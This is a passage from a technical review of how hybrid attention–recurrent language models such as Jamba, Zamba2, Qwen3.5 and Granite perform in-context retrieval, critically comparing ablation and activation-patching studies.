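| Model | Top 1% / random | Top 5% / random | Top 10% / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 68% / −92% | 98% / 6% | 94% / 58% |
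| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 11% / 36% | 93% / 11% | 90% / 39% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | −17% / 10% | 68% / 43% | 97% / 59% |

A negative number means the signal grew. At 5%, the selected channels mattered far more than random ones in both Mamba models, and somewhat more in RecurrentGemma. At 1% the results are inconsistent, so the experiment doesn't identify a few channels that do all the copying. Bajaj and colleagues call the channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads but don't claim a one-to-one match.

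RecurrentGemma is a poor test of whether recurrence can copy on its own, because it also has local attention, and these prompts fit easily inside the 2,048-token attention window. The attention heads could retrieve the token while the recurrent channels only prepare the input or pass on the result.

The signal was also weak, since with 20 repetitions the two Mamba models gave each following token a probability below 0.1%, though this is well above chance. Bajaj and colleagues chose channels for their effect on the right answer, so removing these channels would do more damage than removing random ones even if they supported prediction in general rather than copying in particular. Repeating the ablations on text that requires no copying would show whether the channels specialise in copying.

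## Which layers retrieve in a hybrid model?

In the attention–recurrent hybrids tested so far, the attention layers do the final lookup. Disabling these layers, or even a few of their heads, destroys retrieval. One study's results suggest that the recurrent layers also contribute, although the study concludes that they contribute nothing.

### Jamba and the answer format

AI21 Labs released the first version of Jamba in 2024. To choose its design, the team compared four models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens (Jamba Team, *Jamba*, 2025). One used only attention layers, one used only Mamba layers, and two mixed both types at different ratios.

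| Model | IMDB | NarrativeQA | BoolQ | Log-probability per byte of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 84.1 | 45.8 | 60.9 | −0.543 |
| Mamba only | 48.8 | 27.7 | 61.1 | −0.543 |
| 3 Mamba layers per attention layer | 90.1 | 44.3 | 60.6 | −0.533 |
| 7 Mamba layers per attention layer | 90.5 | 41.9 | 64.4 | −0.533 |

The pure attention and pure Mamba models predicted web text equally well, but Mamba scored 35 points lower on IMDB, a test in which the model reads a few labelled film reviews and then has to label a new one "Positive" or "Negative". The Mamba model often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. It seems to have processed the review but failed to reuse the labels from the examples. Both hybrids used the right labels, even with attention in only one layer out of eight. The gap also appeared in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, where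 Mamba scored 64.0, attention 87.6 and the hybrid 87.1.

An induction head would solve this problem. Each example ends with a colon and a label, so at the final colon the head could find the earlier colons and copy what followed them. The Jamba Team looked for such heads in a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid and found 12 across all three of its attention layers (layers 4, 12 and 20). In the one they show, attention from the final colon goes mostly to the labels in the examples.

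They rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since they report no copying scores or ablations for these heads, and a head that only attends to label words would look the same on this prompt. They also didn't search the Mamba layers for similar patterns.

The head shown is in the first attention layer, so only Mamba layers come before it. If it is a standard induction head, one of those Mamba layers must have recorded at each label that the previous token was a colon. The circuit would then be split, with the previous-token step in a Mamba layer and the matching in attention.

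Another of the team's experiments fits this reading. Jamba's attention layers have no position encoding, and adding rotary embeddings to a 1.3-billion-parameter version made little difference. The team presumes that the Mamba layers before each attention layer supply position information.

### Nine heads in Zamba2

In the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues selected nine attention heads that were especially important for MMLU, seven at position 47 and two at position 59 of the model's 81 layer positions. In each head, they zeroed only the last row of the attention matrix. The head could no longer move information to the final token, where the model gives its answer, but it could still move information between earlier tokens. They left all the Mamba-2 layers intact.

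MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the average score on general-knowledge tests stayed around 70%. The nine heads therefore act as Aggregate heads, which select among summaries of the text. The Mamba-2 layers couldn't replace them.

This shows where the selection step happens, but not where the summarising step before it happens, because the intervention didn't change that step. The Gather heads, which do the summarising, could be in either kind of layer. In Zamba2, Bick and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so they didn't test whether some Mamba-2 heads are just as necessary.

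These nine heads also aren't the model's general retrieval heads. Bick and colleagues separately ranked Zamba2's attention heads by how much each one mattered for looking up a value in a dictionary of 20 entries. Only three of the nine are in the top 50, and the top-ranked head, number 28, isn't one of them. Disabling the top ten dictionary heads lowered MMLU accuracy only from 65.1% to 63.0%, while disabling the top 50 lowered it to 37.7%. Disabling the same top ten had a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowering accuracy from 60.5% to 40.1%. A list of retrieval heads from one task can therefore miss most of the heads that another task needs, even within a single model.

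Zamba2's shared weights complicate the ranking further. Removing head 28 at any one of four depths left the same dictionary accuracy, 13.9%. Bick and colleagues ablated heads by zeroing the output projection, which these depths share, so each test may have removed the head at several depths at once. That could explain why the results match to a tenth of a percentage point, which would be unlikely for four separate interventions. Bick and colleagues instead take such agreement as a sign that a shared head plays the same role wherever it occurs.

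### Do recurrent layers contribute nothing?

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, claim "complete functional segregation" in hybrids, meaning that retrieval depends only on attention and not on the recurrent layers. They tested RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 by removing more and more attention heads and checking whether each model could still find a sentence hidden in a long text.

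To decide which heads to keep, they computed the entropy of each head's attention weights $a_t$:

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

Michalak and Abreu kept the *k* heads with the lowest attention entropy in each attention layer and set the output of the others to zero. A head that attends to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its attention evenly over 4,096 tokens has an entropy of 12 bits. In the main version of the test, they zeroed heads only while the model generated its answer, after it had read the prompt normally.

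| Model | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Retrieval as *k* falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 of 26 | 10 | Stable until it collapses at 1 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 of 38 | 16 | Declines gradually, fails completely at 2 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 of 32 | 32 | Perfect down to 27, then declines and collapses |

All three models scored zero when every attention head was removed. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt didn't restore retrieval, although this method helps purely recurrent models.

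Michalak and Abreu also report that about 15% of the heads, or 5 of the 32 in each layer of Jamba, are enough for near-perfect retrieval. This figure doesn't hold for RecurrentGemma-9B, which fails completely with 2 of 16 heads. Even for Jamba, their account is inconsistent. They describe a sharp drop to zero at 6 heads in one place and a tipping point at 4 in another, yet treat 5 as nearly perfect.

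The method chooses heads as the model runs, so the 15% may differ from token to token. Lin and colleagues found that the active retrieval heads in a transformer change between tokens. A fixed 15% of Jamba's heads might therefore perform much worse.

Entropy is also a crude way to choose which heads to keep. An idle head that puts all its attention on the first token has very low entropy, so the method would keep it and might remove a useful head with broader attention. The paper calls the method suboptimal because Jamba did slightly better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with no attention heads than with five per layer.

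#### What the benchmarks add

Michalak and Abreu ran Jamba on MMLU and GLUE to test whether attention does anything besides retrieve. Keeping only five attention heads per layer lowered the MMLU score by about 6 points, and removing all of them lowered it by about 42. Both changes lowered the GLUE score by less than 10 points. They conclude that attention specialises in retrieval, while the rest of the model handles language in general.

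The abstract's claim that the sparse model keeps 84% of its MMLU performance doesn't fit these results. A 6-point loss would be 16% of the original score only if that score were 37.5%, and a model scoring 37.5% couldn't lose 42 points. The original score was more plausibly near 67%, since the Jamba Team reports 67.3% for the preceding version, Jamba-1.5-Mini. The sparse model would then keep about 91% of its score, and removing all attention would lower the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

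The Zamba2 experiment would lead us to expect the fall to guessing on MMLU. The small loss on GLUE is harder to interpret because most GLUE tasks offer only two or three possible answers, so a model can lose much of its ability without losing many points.

#### The weak baseline of RecurrentGemma-2B

In a further experiment, Michalak and Abreu left all the heads in place and changed which tokens RecurrentGemma-2B could attend to, separately for reading the prompt and for generating the answer. The unmodified model scored only 50.3%. Several restrictions improved it:

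| While reading the prompt | While generating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | Normal attention | 50.3% |
| No attention | Normal attention | 68.8% |
| Normal attention | Only the hidden sentence | 85.7% |
| Normal attention | Everything except the hidden sentence | 3.7% |

RecurrentGemma finds the sentence only half the time, so it is a poor model for showing that an intervention destroys retrieval. Its attention window is part of the problem. The prompts had up to 4,096 tokens, but its attention layers can attend to only the last 2,048. If the prompt lengths and sentence positions were evenly spaced, about four-fifths of the sentences would still be within the window at the end of the prompt. The model must therefore also have missed many sentences within the window.

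The window also weakens the claim of segregation. A sentence that has left the window can influence the answer only if some layer carried its content forward. Michalak and Abreu suggest that the cached keys and values of later tokens preserve this content. That is possible, but the recurrent layers also carry information forward, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The result with no attention during reading is stronger evidence against the claim. In that condition, the attention layers added nothing to the residual stream while the model processed the prompt, so the keys and values they later used to find the sentence could contain only what the embeddings, recurrent layers and feed-forward layers had written. Of these, only the recurrent layers move information between tokens. If a key has to record which token came before, a recurrent layer must have put that information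 there. The model still scored higher than it normally does, so the recurrent layers can prepare the prompt well enough for retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu never removed the recurrent layers, so they didn't directly measure what those layers contribute. A score of zero after removing attention doesn't show that only retrieval failed, because the model may be unable to produce a sensible answer of any kind. When they removed attention during both reading and generation, RecurrentGemma-2B answered one question with "I am a programmer" over and over.

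The ablations are good evidence that these models need attention when they retrieve, but the results don't show that attention alone is enough.

### Removing a whole layer type

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has both a Mamba-2 path and an attention path in each of its 36 blocks. They then measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia:

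| Model | Removed | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 2.03 | 7.6 |
| | All Gated DeltaNet layers | 12.50 | 268,337 |
| | All attention layers | 6.44 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| | All Mamba-2 paths | 5.69 | 295 |
| | All attention paths | 2.88 | 17.7 |

In both models, removing the recurrent part harmed prediction far more than removing attention did. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the recurrent part contributes most to next-token prediction and that attention plays a smaller but important role.

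The Qwen comparison is uneven because it removes 18 Gated DeltaNet layers in one case and only 6 attention layers in the other. The loss rises by an average of about 0.6 nats per Gated DeltaNet layer removed and 0.7 per attention layer. These averages are rough because the damage from removing several layers doesn't simply add up, but they give no reason to think that a recurrent layer matters more than an attention layer. Removing a layer from Qwen also removes its feed-forward part, which doesn't directly move information between tokens.

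To control for the number of layers removed, Borobia and colleagues compared removing the six attention layers with removing six random layers. Removing the attention layers gave a perplexity of 625. Without the one random trial that removed the first layer, the other four averaged 350, so by this comparison the attention layers are somewhat more important than a random set of six. The excluded trial had a perplexity of 204,370. Including it raises the random average to 41,154, about 66 times the figure for attention, and makes the attention layers look unusually dispensable.

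The Falcon-H1 comparison is cleaner because it removes either all 36 Mamba-2 paths or all 36 attention paths, and leaves the feed-forward layers intact. The loss still rises more than three times as much without Mamba-2 as without attention.

All of this is consistent with attention doing the retrieval, because the few tokens that need a distant lookup barely affect the average loss. Borobia and colleagues used short prompts and no retrieval tasks, so they didn't test retrieval directly.

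Their benchmark scores can't settle the question either. On MMLU, Qwen fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without Gated DeltaNet and to 21.4% without attention, and Falcon-H1 fell from 56.8% to between 22% and 23% when either of its components was removed. All four results are at or below the level of guessing, so they can't be used to distinguish one kind of damage from another.

### How much attention does a hybrid need?

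If a few heads do most of the retrieval, a hybrid should need few full-attention layers. The largest comparison is *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). According to Borobia and colleagues' summary, it trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, covering six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full attention. Models with three to six linear layers per full-attention layer matched transformers on recall. The kinds of linear attention that did best on their own were not always the best in a hybrid.

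The Jamba Team found that Mamba-2 outperformed Mamba-1 in models without attention, but Mamba-1 did better in hybrids. The team suggests that Mamba-2's main advantage, its larger state, matters less once attention layers can collect information from the whole context. If so, attention layers take over the recall of distant details during hybrid training, and a recurrent layer's performance without attention is a poor guide to its usefulness in a hybrid.

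The Jamba Team also saw no substantial difference between three and seven Mamba layers per attention layer, and chose seven because it needs less computation. The seven-layer version scored 2.4 points lower on NarrativeQA and 3.8 points higher on BoolQ, both of which ask questions about a passage. The team compared only one model per ratio, so neither difference is strong evidence that one ratio is better. The team cites a 2024 study by Roger Waleffe and colleagues as independent support for its design. According to Bick and colleagues, that study found that Mamba-based models need much longer training to do well on MMLU.

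A hybrid model can perform well over long contexts even when only one in eight layers uses attention. Jamba-1.5-Mini has 4 attention layers out of 32, and Jamba-1.5-Large has 9 out of 72. On RULER, a set of long-context tests that includes finding hidden items, they scored 86.1 and 93.9 respectively at 256,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5-Large scored 95.1, while Llama-3.1-70B, which uses attention in every layer, scored 66.6. The developers trained these models on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that hybrids retrieve better.

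The same holds when windowed layers replace recurrent ones. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same data with full attention, 256-token sliding windows, or a mix of three windowed layers to each full-attention layer. On RULER, at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the mix scored 33.2, full attention 33.6, and windows alone 7.9. Full attention in a quarter of the layers was therefore enough to retrieve nearly as well as full attention in all of them, though none of these small models retrieved very well.

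### Where should the attention layers go?

Bick and colleagues recommend placing attention near the middle of a hybrid, because they found Gather and Aggregate heads near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and two recurrent models. To test placement directly, they also trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model scored only 33% on MMLU. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements left the score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring a single attention head in that layer raised it from 33% to 44%.

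This is convincing evidence about one layer of Llama, but it is weaker as advice for hybrids trained from scratch, where heads can form wherever the designers have put attention. The important heads in Zamba2 are 58% and 73% of the way through the network. When Borobia and colleagues removed Qwen3.5-0.8B's layers one at a time, scores on MMLU and a science exam fell most after the removal of an attention layer about two-thirds of the way up. But the induction-like heads in Jamba were in early, middle and late attention layers.

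Falcon-H1 has attention at every depth, so training could have concentrated retrieval anywhere. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from the middle third of the blocks, GSM8K accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Removing it from the early third left accuracy at 4%, and removing it from the late third left it at 26%. On MMLU, removing attention from the early third did the most damage, reducing accuracy from 56.8% to 27.8%. These results are consistent with a special role for the middle layers but don't establish it, because the GSM8K tests used only 50 problems and removing attention from early layers disrupts all the later ones.

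Depth may matter because a head in the middle of the network can pass a retrieved fact to later layers for further processing, while a head in the last layer can only influence the next token directly. The models Godey and Artzi built can be used to test this difference.

### Models with a separate copying module

Godey and Artzi add a copying module after the last layer. Like an attention head, it compares a query from the current position with a key from every earlier position. But instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, it turns the attention weights directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. If "Marchetti" occurs twice and gets weights of 0.5 and 0.3, its copying probability is 0.8. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

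$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

The model computes a new *λ*, the share given to copying, for each token. With *λ* = 0.6 and an ordinary probability of 0.01, "Marchetti" gets a final probability of about 0.48. Training uses only the usual next-token objective, so the model has to learn when to copy and from where.

In the needle test, the model had to find a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. BABILong also places facts in a long text, but its questions can require combining several of them.

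| Layers | Needle, without module | Needle, with module | BABILong, without module | BABILong, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.7 | 54.8 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| 3:1 mix | 58.2 | 83.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| Windows of 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

With the module, the windowed model finds the number almost every time, even though its other layers can't look back further than 256 tokens at once. A single long-range lookup at the end of the network is therefore enough for copying. The full-attention models do worse on this task partly because the researchers trained all these models on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and full attention works poorly on much longer ones. But on BABILong, the windowed model gains only 2.3 points from the module and remains far behind the models with full-attention layers, probably because the module finds facts too late for any layer to combine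 them. That would be a reason to include some long-range attention earlier in the network.

The module also changes which heads the rest of the model develops. Godey and Artzi ran a prefix-matching test with 64 random tokens, repeated once, and counted every head that scored above 0.3 as an induction head. Ordinary models had 13 to 15. Models with the module had only 4, with most of the induction usually concentrated in one of them, yet they copied better. The number of induction heads therefore depends on what else in the architecture can copy. A hybrid might likewise develop fewer of them if its recurrent layers copy well over short distances, so a low count wouldn't mean it copies poorly.

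The count is a limited measure of how the work is divided, because it depends on the threshold and Godey and Artzi didn't ablate the remaining heads to test whether the models still need them. They also attribute most of the module's benefit to a better training signal, because the gains mostly vanished when they stopped the module's gradients from reaching the rest of the network. The heads may therefore have changed both because the training signal improved and because the module took over their work.

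The module can't replace the whole induction circuit, because an earlier layer still has to record at each position which token came before it. Godey and Artzi counted only the heads that do the matching, so it remains unknown whether their models keep the usual previous-token heads.

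## What do recurrent layers contribute to retrieval?

In Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, recurrent layers identify which entry a question is about, and attention layers then look that entry up. Zeng and colleagues found this by transplanting the outputs of recurrent layers between prompts as well as removing them. Michalak and Abreu's claim that retrieval depends on attention alone therefore doesn't hold for all hybrids.

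### The lookup task

Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood". It then asks for the value of one key and supplies the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". Every key and value is a single token. Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 prompts in each of three formats: the key=value format above, a bulleted list, and a version that puts the value first ("iron is the value of elder"). Their four main models, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and Granite 4.0-H with 1 and 7 billion, answered at least 99% of the prompts in the first format correctly.

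To find out where the answer first appears in Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues cut the network off after each layer in turn and connected that layer directly to the output. They checked which of the eight values had the highest logit, and rescaled the score so that guessing gives 0 and the complete model gives 1. The score stayed at 0 through layer 18 and jumped to 0.67 when they included layer 19, which they call the reader. Layer 19 is the model's fifth full-attention layer, so the first four weren't enough to produce the answer. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose gradually. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score but only 47% of its knowledge score.

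In the complete model, layer 19 puts 83% of its attention on the correct entry, which suggests that the lookup happens there rather than in an earlier layer. An earlier layer could in principle still hold the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

### The Encode block

The 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B form eight blocks of three, each followed by an attention layer. To remove a block, Zeng and colleagues set the output of its recurrent layers to zero at every token and left the feed-forward and attention layers in place.

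Removing the first block, called the Encode block, lowered accuracy from 100% to 1%. Removing only its first layer lowered it to 5%. In another test, "apple=red" was changed to "apple=yellow", and the block's output at "yellow" was replaced with the output it had produced for "red". The model answered "red" in 98% of cases, and a similar test on the keys gave the same figure. Restoring the original input embedding worked every time. The block therefore re-encodes each token's identity in a form that later layers can use, without adding any information that the embedding lacks.

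A much simpler operation can replace the block for this task. Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear map from the block's inputs to its outputs and applied it to each token separately. Retrieval stayed at 100%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block must do other things that matter for ordinary language.

Damage from removing the first layer is poor evidence of a retrieval mechanism. Zeroing the Encode block's recurrent outputs also raised perplexity to 1,059, so the model could barely predict text. Borobia and colleagues found that the first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B changes the residual stream by about twice the stream's incoming size, far more than any other layer. Later layers were trained on input that includes that change, so removing it gives them very unfamiliar input. Transformers also depend heavily on their first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from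 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it was the only layer whose deletion clearly raised perplexity.

Zeng and colleagues compare the Encode block to a Gather head, which collects a segment's contents at one token. But retrieval still worked with a linear map in place that treats each token separately and so can't collect information from other tokens. Some other layer must connect "mango" with "wood". Removing any one of the next three blocks only partly reduced the reader's attention to the correct entry, from 0.83 to between 0.53 and 0.73, so several layers may share this step, possibly including the early attention layers.

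### The Address block

The recurrent block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, has a more specific role. Zeng and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. At the final token of one prompt, they replaced the block's output with its output from the other prompt, the donor. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then gave the donor's answer, and the reader's attention moved to the donor's entry. The figures for the other two formats were 97% and 98%.

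Only this block, which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block, changed the answer to the donor's when its output was transplanted at the final token. Transplanting its output at the dictionary tokens didn't work. In both Qwen models, the block works only as a whole, since no single layer could redirect the answer. In the 1-billion-parameter Granite model, one of the block's nine layers redirected 93% of answers by itself.

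#### Query or keys?

The reader compares a query at the final token with keys at the dictionary tokens, and the Address block could affect either. Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block, then recomputed the reader's attention with the query from one run and the keys from the other. They measured selectivity, the log attention on the correct entry minus the average log attention on the other entries. The last column converts selectivity into how many times more attention the correct entry gets than a typical other entry.

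| Query | Keys | Selectivity | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5.45 | 233 |
| Without the Address block | Normal | 1.36 | 4 |
| Normal | Without the Address block | 4.80 | 122 |

The block mainly affects the query. When the query was computed without the block, the correct entry got the most attention on only about half the prompts, whereas it always did when the keys were computed without the block.

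#### What the recurrent state carries

The Address block could get its information from its own recurrent state or from what earlier layers write at the final token. To test which, Zeng and colleagues ran the donor and host prompts up to the second-to-last token and copied the states of the three Address layers from the donor to the host. The model then processed the host's own final token. Copying these states redirected 99% of answers. Copying the state of the first block or of the block just before the Address block had no effect, and neither did giving the Address block the donor's input at the final token.

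So the state already contains the target before the last token arrives, and several earlier blocks help put it there. Zeng and colleagues computed the Address block's output with some earlier blocks left out. The output could still redirect the answer when they left out any one of three blocks, but not when they left out all three.

The prompt makes this step fairly easy because the start of the answer repeats the key. In "The value of mango is", the state has to carry "mango" across only a few tokens. A prompt that includes the question only once and then continues for a thousand tokens would test whether the state can retain the question for longer.

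### What does the address contain?

The donor and host share a dictionary, so these transplants don't show what information the Address block passes to the reader. It could be the key ("mango"), the entry's place in the list ("fourth"), or a pointer to "wood" itself, since any of these would produce the donor's answer.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated these possibilities in transformers by using prompts that pair names and items differently. In one example, the host prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is about Ann. If the transplanted activation means "the second entry", the model should answer the host prompt with "jam". If it means "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to "pie", the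 model should answer "pie".

Transformers mixed all three signals. In a list of 20 entries, Gemma-2-2B relied on position for the first and last, but position explained only about 20% of its answers for entries in the middle. The same test on a hybrid would show whether recurrent layers produce a similar mix.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt that asked for the fruit in a list. They copied the queries of a few attention heads from that prompt into another that asked for the vehicle in a different list, and the model chose the fruit from the second list instead. This worked in 86% of cases for categories of objects. The two lists had no items in common, so the queries must have carried the category itself.

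The effect was much weaker when the question came before the list. The model then relied more on marking items as matches as it processed them. Zeng and colleagues always put the question last, so a hybrid given the question first may depend less on its Address block.

Terminology differs between papers. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), an "address" is a label stored next to the information to be retrieved, and a "pointer" is a copy of that label at a later token, which the model uses to find the information. In those terms, the Address block builds a pointer.

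### Why removal can leave the answer intact

Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100% in the first format, but the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the logit gap between the correct value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Two later attention layers, 23 and 27, recovered the answer. Zeng and colleagues explain that the recurrent blocks after the Address block also carry a weaker signal about which key is in the question, which normally makes little difference.

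For example, using invented numbers, suppose the Address block adds 10 points to the entry it selects and the later blocks add 3, and the model answers with the entry that has the most points.

| Condition | "mango" (host's question) | "banana" (donor's question) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13 | 0 | mango |
| Address block removed | 3 | 0 | mango |
| Address block transplanted | 3 | 10 | banana |

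The weak signal has no competition when the block is removed, but a transplant adds a strong signal pointing to the wrong entry.

Another result from the same model supports this explanation. When Zeng and colleagues cut the network off after layer 19, so that the later readers could not contribute, removing the Address block lowered accuracy from 75% to 35%.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this kind of redundancy to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. Removing one input shows whether the model needs it, and transplanting it can show whether it is enough to change the answer, but neither result implies the other.

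Backups are also common in transformers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter transformer and found that a later attention layer partly compensated by contributing more. Standard rankings, which score each head by the damage caused by removing it alone, can miss such backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads this way, a known backup head ranked above another head only 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The paper then removed the three main heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, which raised the figure to 94%.

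#### What this means for ablation studies

If Zeng and colleagues had relied only on removal experiments, they would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen3.5-9B, that the Encode block is the retrieval mechanism and the Address block is unnecessary.

The layer-by-layer results of Borobia and colleagues have the same weakness. Layer 15, the attention layer that mattered most in their tests of Qwen3.5-0.8B, is also the first reader in Zeng and colleagues' analysis. But removing any single layer of the Address block before layer 15 left lookup accuracy at 90% or higher, while removing the whole block lowered accuracy to 13%, so a search that removes one layer at a time would probably miss the block.

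Transplants, by contrast, can overstate a component's contribution, because a strong foreign signal may override routes that the model normally uses. Despite the 99% success rate, the logit gap suggests that the Address block supplies closer to half of what Qwen3.5-9B needs, although later layers may have compensated for part of the loss.

#### Three figures for one removal

Zeng and colleagues report three accuracies for Qwen3.5-9B without its Address block. Accuracy is 1.00 with the standard prompt format and 0.35 in the version cut off after layer 19. Their comparison of model sizes gives 0.92, which matches the average over the three prompt formats (1.00, 1.00 and 0.76). The figure for the 0.8-billion-parameter model also matches its average over the formats, though the paper doesn't describe either figure as an average.

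The whole difference between 1.00 and 0.92 comes from the value-first format. The later readers can therefore fully replace the Address block's contribution in the other two formats, but only partly in the value-first format.

### Exchanging blocks between architectures

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite uses Mamba-2. The two layer types have different update rules, and the models' developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an Address block from one family works in the other. Because the two families represent information differently, they fitted linear maps between the families' activations, without changing any model weights.

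The first transplants moved only the block's output at the final token. Transplants from the small Qwen model to the small Granite model redirected 98% of answers, and those in the other direction redirected 91%. Between the larger models, transplants redirected 99% from Qwen to Granite and 83% from Granite to Qwen. Transplants within the receiving model redirected between 92% and 100%.

A harder test replaced the receiver's Address block with the donor's, so the donor's block had to process the receiver's text itself. Three controls tested whether a simpler change would be enough: removing the block without a replacement, replacing it with a linear map, and inserting the donor's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero.

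| Donor and receiver | No replacement | Linear map | Recurrence zeroed | Complete donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B into Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B into Qwen 0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B into Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B into Qwen 9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

In the first three rows, the donor's recurrent computation clearly matters, since none of the controls scores close to it. The result in the last row is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues measured it after layer 19, where the intact model scores 0.75, so the donor block reversed only about a quarter of the drop caused by removal. With 100 prompts, the difference between 0.46 and 0.35 could be partly due to chance. They suggest that the transfer is harder because Granite 7B splits the work between two Address blocks with an attention layer between them,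 and the experiment left that attention layer out.

Linear maps between models can create misleading matches. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns that a map trained to improve task performance can make two networks work together by producing activations unlike any the receiving network normally has. Fitting the map to match activations directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, is safer, but it still shows only that the two blocks have compatible inputs and outputs on this task. They may compute the result differently.

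### Larger models use several blocks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The 35B-A3B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Address blocks | Main readers | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
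| 4B | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, the reader right after the Address block influences the queries of later readers, so redirecting it also redirects them. In the two largest models, each reader depends on nearby Address blocks, so Zeng and colleagues had to transplant several blocks together to redirect the answer.

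Size isn't the only factor. The 7-billion-parameter Granite model, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, already has two Address blocks, each with its own reader. Transplanting only the first block moved its reader's attention to the donor's entry but changed at most 6% of answers, while transplanting both blocks changed 90% to 100%.

Removing the Address blocks does no harm in the 27B model but lowers accuracy to 34% in the 35B-A3B model, so redundancy does not simply increase with size. The 35B-A3B model is the only mixture-of-experts model in the Qwen comparison, so the comparison cannot show whether the experts are the reason.

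All of these results come from one preprint and one artificial task. Because the answers are single tokens, the task doesn't test an important part of ordinary retrieval, which is continuing to copy a longer answer after its first token. An induction head could do this without the Address block. Eight pairs also fit in a short prompt, so the tests provide little evidence about finding one sentence in a long document.

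### How the circuit compares with induction

In classical induction, the final token is the cue, so at the second A the induction head forms its query from A. In the lookup task, the final token doesn't indicate which key the question is about, so another layer must first move information about the key to that position.

| Step | Classical induction | Qwen3.5 and Granite in the lookup task |
|---|---|---|
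| Link the key to its value | A previous-token head | Not located |
| Form the query | The current token supplies it | The Address block builds it |
| Match and copy | An induction head | The reader, a full-attention layer |

Full attention still performs the matching step. But the reader is not simply an induction head, which would copy whatever followed the key. That would give the wrong answer in the value-first format, where the value comes before the key, yet transplants redirected Qwen3.5-9B almost as often in that format as in the others.

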